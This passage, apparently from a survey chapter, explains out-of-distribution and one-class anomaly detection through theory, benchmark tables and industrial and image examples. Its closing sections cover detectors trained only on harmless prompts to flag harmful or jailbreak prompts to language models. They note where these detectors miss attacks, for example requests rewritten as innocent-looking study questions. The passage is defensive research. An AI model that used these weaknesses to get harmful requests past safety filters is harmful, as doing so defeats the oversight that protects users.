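Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that requiring one rate for all situations is too strict. They also consider a weaker requirement, under which an algorithm must always reach the desired accuracy but may need far more data in some situations than in others.

Even the weaker form is impossible if we assume only that normal and abnormal data occupy separate regions. Suppose all anomalies take a single value between 0 and 1 that normal data never take. A detector that rejects only that value is perfect, but a finite sample of normal data leaves infinitely many values that it could be. Garov and Chaudhuri used this example to disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper that a perfect detector in a sufficiently simple model class would make the task learnable. They also proved that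 if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is abnormal, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions that don't overlap. With 10% anomalies, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

Further assumptions change the result:

| Assumption | Learnable in the weaker sense? | One sample size for all situations? |
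|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal regions are separate | No | No |
| A gap of known size lies between them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| Separate regions, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| Separate regions, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
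| Separate regions, a convex normal region, and normal data with a density | Yes | No |

Smoothness helps because a smooth density falls gradually to zero at the edge of its region. If the normal density is smooth, few normal inputs lie close to the abnormal region, so the detector can restrict what it accepts to places where normal data are clearly dense. If the abnormal density is smooth, few anomalies lie close to normal data, so small balls around the training examples contain hardly any anomalies.

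If the normal region is convex, every point on a straight line between two normal points is also normal, so the detector can safely accept everything enclosed by the training examples. But if nearly all the normal data lie exactly on a circle, the polygon formed by any finite sample leaves out nearly all of the circle. Requiring the normal data to have a density rules this out, because they then cannot concentrate on an infinitely thin edge.

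When the gap $\tau$ is known, the algorithm accepts every input within a distance $\tau$ of some training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, because none can be that close to normal data, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training examples fill the normal region. But the user has to know $\tau$ in advance, much like the radius in DROCC, and can't estimate it from normal data. The algorithm can also need an enormous number of examples. If the normal data fill a ball of radius 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, covering the ball takes at least $2^d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which is more than a million when $d$ is 20.

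## Abnormal inputs that resemble normal ones

A detector may accept abnormal inputs that closely resemble normal ones for three reasons. The two kinds of data may overlap so much that no detector could separate them. They may be separable, but only by a difference that the detector's features leave out or obscure. Or someone may have altered the input so that the detector would accept it.

### When the data overlap

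In the previous section's main example, normal readings followed a standard Gaussian and the anomalies centred on 3. Suppose the anomalies centre on 0.5 instead, with the same spread. The best possible score is still the reading itself, but its AUC is now only

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.64$$

At a false alarm rate of 5%, this score catches 13% of the anomalies. To catch 95% of them, it would have to reject 87% of the normal readings. No detector can do better, even one trained on unlimited labelled examples of both classes.

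A one-class detector does even worse, because its training data doesn't show which side the anomalies lie on. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has the same false alarm rate, catches only 8% of the anomalies, and using distance from 0 as the score gives an AUC of 0.54. A tighter boundary can't help, since this one is already as tight as possible at that false alarm rate.

More or better measurements can help. If an engineer takes 16 independent readings of each item and averages them, the spread shrinks to a quarter while the shift stays at 0.5. The best AUC rises to 0.92, and the share of abnormal items caught at a 5% false alarm rate rises to 64%.

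With real data, the distributions of normal and abnormal inputs are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether errors come from overlap between them or from a poor detector. One check is to train an ordinary classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies. If it separates the classes well, the features contain enough information to distinguish them, and the one-class detector failed to use it. If it doesn't, the classes may overlap, or the features or the classifier may be inadequate.

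### How pretrained features raised the scores

A network trained from scratch on 5,000 photographs of ships has to learn which features matter from those photographs alone. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to distinguish hundreds of kinds of objects, so ships and trucks tend to get different features before the detector uses any normal data. A simple score, such as the distance to the nearest normal images in feature space, is then enough.

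CLIP doesn't even need normal images. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar features. To detect anything other than a ship, Liznerski and colleagues compare a picture with two captions, "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If $a$ and $b$ are the picture's cosine similarities to the first and second captions, the anomaly score is

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{100(a-b)}}$$

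A picture with $a=0.27$ and $b=0.24$ scores 0.05, and swapping the two values gives 0.95. This score produced the AUC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD. Miyai and colleagues describe later detectors that reach around 0.99, so such tests can now show almost no difference between methods.

Liznerski and colleagues ask whether this test is fair, since the anomalies may have been in CLIP's pretraining data. CLIP's developers found that removing overlapping data hardly changed its results on average, so memorized test images are unlikely to explain its performance. But the pretraining data still included many other images of trucks and frogs.

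### Classes that differ only in detail

Ships and trucks differ in shape, colour and background, so a detector that misses one of these differences can still succeed by using the others. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) built tests in which the normal and abnormal classes differ very little. They used datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes, and in each one they randomly chose a quarter of the classes as abnormal and treated the rest as normal. The table gives average AUCs over three random splits.

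| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence, trained with class labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR features, distance from the centre | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation features, distance from the centre | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion model, perceptual error | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

SimCLR learns to match altered copies of the same image, and the rotation method learns to recognize how far an image has been turned. The diffusion model fills in hidden parts of an image, and its score measures how different the result looks from the original. None of the three uses class labels, and all of them perform close to chance on faces and cars.

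Yang and colleagues call this label blindness and prove when it must occur. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ (say, the person and the pose) and $x_2$ (the expression), and the training task depends only on $x_1$. If the network keeps no more information than the task requires, its features $z$ contain nothing about the expression:

$$I(x_2;z)=0$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. Restricting the training set to certain expressions doesn't change this, because the choice of expressions depends only on $x_2$ and carries no information about $x_1$.

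The assumption of perfect compression is strong. Real networks usually keep more information than their task requires, and real attributes are seldom fully independent. The problem may not arise when the classes look different. On CIFAR-10, for example, SimCLR features did reasonably well compared with the labelled classifier.

The performance of CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted to reject unfamiliar images, depends heavily on what its pretraining covered. Many captions in its training data name the make and model of a car, and it did better on cars than the classifier trained with labels. On faces, it did worse than random guessing when it used the scoring method in the table, and it reached only 0.587 with its best method. Yang and colleagues point out that captions containing "angry" don't always go with pictures of faces, and give an example where the picture showed a fist.

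They also argue that no dataset can rule out such anomalies. A collection of diseases assembled today contains no future diseases, and a future disease may look much like a present one. They acknowledge that this may not matter if the only aim is to detect disease of any kind, but it does matter if the detector has to identify a disease as new.

### When irrelevant features drown out the relevant one

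Adding features until one captures the difference creates another problem. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) analyses a detector with $d$ independent features. The normal data follow a standard Gaussian in every feature, and the anomalies differ only by a shift of $\Delta$ in one. Because the shifted feature isn't known in advance, the detector scores an input by its squared distance from the centre, $\|x\|^2$.

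For normal data, this score has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The shift adds $\Delta^2$ on average, however many features there are, so it gets smaller relative to the noise as features are added. Reiss and colleagues prove that the gap between the share of anomalies caught and the false alarm rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

With a shift of 3 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 85% of the anomalies when the data have one feature, 49% with ten, 16% with a hundred and about 7% with a thousand. Someone who knew which feature to check, and in which direction, would catch 91% however many features there were. The added features don't make the anomalies less separable from normal data, but the detector misses more of them because it has no information about which feature to check.

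A small medical dataset shows both sides of the trade-off. Reiss and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients and tested whether it could detect diabetes. They added the dataset's eight attributes one by one, starting with the most relevant. The AUC rose through the fourth attribute and fell with each later one. Ordering the attributes by relevance requires knowing who has diabetes, so someone with data only from healthy patients couldn't find the best four this way.

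They then looked for the same effect in image features. Each test treated one value of an attribute, such as one hair colour, as normal and all others as abnormal. The table compares two scores computed on the same features from DINO, a pretrained network. One is the distance to the nearest normal images, and the other comes from a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies.

| Dataset | Attribute | AUC, nearest neighbours | AUC, linear classifier |
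|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated cars | Camera height | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| | Camera direction | 0.911 | 0.973 |
| | Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Posed faces | Head angle | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | Person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Celebrity faces | Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| | Hair style | 0.553 | 0.846 |
| | Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

So the features did contain hair colour and expression, but distance in feature space mostly reflected other things. This also limits the label-blindness explanation, because even CSI, a self-supervised method trained only on the normal images, kept enough information for a linear classifier to average 0.827 on the celebrity faces, although nearest neighbours scored only 0.507.

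But the gap between the columns overstates what a better one-class score could gain, because the classifier was given unusual hair as the definition of abnormal. A set of photographs of people with brown hair doesn't indicate whether a blond person or an unusual pose should count as abnormal.

Reiss and colleagues conclude that a detector needs some guidance about which attributes matter. A follow-up paper, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), recommends using the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. It also argues that scaling up pretrained models won't produce one representation that suits every task.

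The theorem may be too pessimistic for many tasks because it assumes that the anomaly affects a single feature. If every feature shifts by $\delta$ instead, the score rises by $d\delta^2$ on average, which grows faster with $d$ than the noise does, so more features make detection easier. Unfamiliar objects change many features at once, which may be why they are so easy to detect with large networks.

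The theorem also assumes that normal data vary equally in all directions. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern inside language models. They converted the models' internal activations into 16,384 features and grouped harmless examples into clusters. In three of the models, about 20 directions typically explained 90% of the variance within a cluster.

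However, their results also support dropping irrelevant features. When they scored inputs only on the features most often active on harmless text, the AUC rose from 0.781 to 0.900 on one model and from 0.766 to 0.856 on another. On the other four models, it rose or fell by at most 0.014. Choosing features this way requires no anomalous examples, but it can discard a feature that is active only on harmful text.

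### Normal data made of several groups

One-versus-rest tests have only one normal class, but in practice normal data can span many, such as a factory's ten products or the different kinds of healthy patients a hospital sees. Reiss and colleagues also reversed their tests. For each attribute, they treated one value as abnormal and all the others as normal.

When the normal data included several car models instead of one, the AUC of nearest neighbours on unadapted ImageNet features fell from 0.997 to 0.879. The AUC of PANDA, which first fine-tunes those features on the normal data, fell from 0.997 to 0.781. With one normal group, fine-tuning had been harmless or slightly helpful on all three datasets. It probably hurts with several groups because PANDA trains with Deep SVDD's loss, which pulls all the normal data towards one centre and so removes differences between groups that the detector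 needs to detect a new one.

Liznerski and colleagues found that outlier exposure needed more auxiliary images to reach its best performance when the normal data combined many classes.

Labels for the normal groups can improve detection. When Reiss and colleagues fine-tuned a network to classify the known car models, the AUC for detecting an unknown model rose to 0.968. Labels for facial expressions raised the AUC for an unknown expression from 0.547 with unadapted features to 0.708. But labels for the wrong attribute made detection worse. A network trained to classify camera direction had an AUC of only 0.671 on unknown car models, because it had learned to ignore the differences between car models.

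### Small defects and misplaced parts

Methods that use pretrained features have also nearly solved MVTec AD, the best-known benchmark for industrial defects. It contains 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures, with 73 types of defect. Using all the normal training images, *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.992 for its own method and 0.995 for the earlier AnomalyDINO. On VisA, a harder collection, SubspaceAD scores 0.982 and AnomalyDINO 0.976. Even with only one normal image per category, *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) reports 0.964 on MVTec AD, rising to 0.989 with sixteen.

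These figures measure how well a detector ranks defective images above intact ones. Finding the defect within the image is harder. In the same experiments, the pixel-level AUC was between 0.972 and 0.978, but the F1 score at the best threshold was only 0.595 to 0.623. Because defective pixels are rare, a detector can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms.

Some defects aren't visible in any single place. The survey *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) describes MVTec LOCO, a collection of 3,644 images in five categories. The collection separates structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, such as a missing or misplaced part.

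Many defect detectors compare small patches of an image with patches from normal images, which works much better for scratches than for logical errors. Suppose a normal box has two compartments and contains one apple and one orange, in either order. A box with two apples is abnormal, but each compartment looks exactly as it does in half of the normal boxes. A detector that scores the compartments separately can do no better than an AUC of 0.5, however well its features represent apples.

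A score for the whole box could catch the error, but it would be less sensitive to a scratch on one apple, for the reason Reiss and colleagues give. Features from large image models reduce this trade-off because they describe each patch partly in terms of its surroundings, but they don't necessarily represent the number or arrangement of parts.

### Inputs altered in order to pass

An attacker can look for changes that lower the anomaly score without changing what the input is. Certificates like OCSDF's bound the effect of such changes, but only when the changes are very small. For detectors without such a guarantee, researchers measure how much performance falls under attack.

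In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a drone detector meant for devices with little computing power. Drones were the normal class. The detector used one of three small pretrained networks, with 3 to 11 million parameters, and a final layer designed to draw a closed boundary around the normal class. It was also trained on some known anomalies (birds and airliners), so this wasn't a pure one-class test.

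Without any attack, all three versions did much better than chance, even on kinds of anomaly absent from training. They did noticeably worse on cranes and jeeps than on flying objects. To a person, an eagle looks more like a drone than a jeep does, so the anomalies that are hardest for a network to detect aren't necessarily the ones that look most normal to people.

The attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector. Changes of up to about 1.6% of the brightness range per pixel had only a mild effect, but changes of up to 25% reduced average precision almost to chance for nearly every kind of anomaly. A 25% change can be plainly visible, so this result doesn't mean that imperceptible changes defeat these detectors. The largest network was consistently more robust than the other two. Lau and colleagues suggest that telling one class from everything else may be easier than telling many classes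 apart, which would make the learned features more robust.

They also tested a popular explanation of why such attacks work. According to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, networks are vulnerable because they rely on features like fine texture, which help predict the right class but are easy to alter. On this view, accurate networks are bound to be somewhat vulnerable.

To test this, Lau and colleagues made datasets in which only these fragile features matched the labels, then trained new networks on them. With the smallest and largest networks, the new networks predicted the labels of similar images almost perfectly. With the medium-sized network, they did no better than chance at the two higher attack strengths. On ordinary photographs, the new networks trained at the highest strength did no better than chance for all three sizes.

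A detector can therefore learn fragile features that don't help with its task. Removing them might make the detector more robust with little loss of accuracy. But the study covers one normal class and three networks, and neither a network's size nor its robustness predicted whether its fragile features were useful.

### Detectors trained on harmless prompts

All three causes apply to language model prompts. Filters for harmful prompts usually learn from known examples, but people keep inventing new ways to get past them. Several recent detectors instead learn only from harmless prompts.

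In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained T3, the best-documented example, on about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three existing models each convert a prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. T3 then measures in four ways how closely each vector fits among those of the harmless prompts, and a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture turns the twelve results into a score.

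| Harmful test data | AUC, one-class SVM | AUC, Gaussian mixture | FPR95, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.020 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.173 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.454 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.585 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.828 | 0.680 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.876 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.876 |

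T3 detects offensive posts almost perfectly. It does far worse on XSTest, a collection built around harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording.

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of harmless prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful ones. Their published figures probably follow the other common definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when 5% of the harmless ones are flagged. On another test, OR-Bench, which had 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 harmless ones, T3's values are all multiples of 1/600. If the figures are miss rates, the SVM version misses 2% of the offensive posts and 88% of the XSTest prompts.

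The scores may also be higher than they would be if each user's prompt were tested alone. Two of the four measures depend on how close a prompt is to the other prompts in the test, so a batch of similar harmful prompts may be easier to flag than a single one. With only the other two measures, FPR95 rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%, although the AUC stayed at 0.949 or higher.

Ganguly and colleagues report two direct tests of detecting harmful text that resembles harmless text, with opposite results. In one, the normal data were chatbot responses that people preferred, and the anomalies were the responses they rejected. The two often differed by only a few words, and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95. No method did significantly better than an AUC of 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the data, because many of the preferred responses also contained profanity. The two classes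 overlap, at least in these vectors, so a tighter boundary wouldn't help.

In the other test, an existing attack rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions. T3 detected these with an AUC of 0.98, so their vectors were evidently still unusual. But a detector could reach this score based on the style of the rewritten questions alone. A harder test would compare them with harmless study questions in the same style and on the same subjects.

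How easily harmful prompts can be separated from harmless ones depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which studies how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer, found that harmful prompts were harder to separate from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts than from everyday requests. Many of these harmless prompts touch on subjects like drugs or crime without asking for anything forbidden.

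### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A one-class detector can also flag harmless text merely because it is unfamiliar. T3's main tests don't measure this, because their harmless prompts came from the same sources as the training data. For instance, its AUC of over 0.99 on harmful requests about computer code may be high partly because the subject was unfamiliar.

Chen and colleagues did measure it. Their detectors use a language model's activations at the end of its response, so they screen finished exchanges instead of prompts. One detector, FreqMask-KM, finds the nearest cluster of harmless examples and adds up the activations' differences from its centre across the commonly active features. Another, LearnedMask-LoRA, measures how badly a small model fitted to that cluster reconstructs the activations. The table averages their results over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters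 and three kinds of harmful content.

| Method | AUC | Harmful cases caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with harmful examples | 0.986 | 94% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% |

The classifier's result shows that the activations clearly contain the difference, which rules out overlap as the main problem. Even the best detectors trained without harmful examples miss more than a third of harmful cases at this false alarm rate. Deep SVDD is no better than guessing, and its results vary widely between runs.

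When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources to the test, FreqMask-KM's AUC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the language model. On three of the six models, the AUC was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank the harmless text as more abnormal than the harmful text.

They fixed this by adjusting the scores in each cluster with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, which raised the AUC to at least 0.962 on every model. This is no longer one-class classification. The examples used for the adjustment also came from the same sources as the test data, so a new unfamiliar source could cause the same problem.

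Other detectors apply methods from earlier sections to different features. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) fits an isolation forest to the paths that harmless prompts take through a model's layers. For models that also accept images, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder on internal signals from safe inputs.

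*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) deals most directly with requests that hide their purpose. It separates a prompt's goal from how that goal is presented (its framing), and looks for framing that is unusual compared with about 1,200 harmless prompts. This follows the advice to keep only the relevant attributes, but it depends on harmful requests being framed differently from harmless ones. One version also uses harmful prompts to choose which layer of the model to examine, which made detection more accurate in most cases.

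Another remedy is to include borderline harmless prompts in the training data. For OR-Bench, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 harmless prompts of a kind that chatbots often refuse by mistake. The SVM version reached an AUC of 0.934 against openly toxic prompts. Its FPR95 probably means that it still missed a quarter of the toxic prompts at a false alarm rate of 5%.
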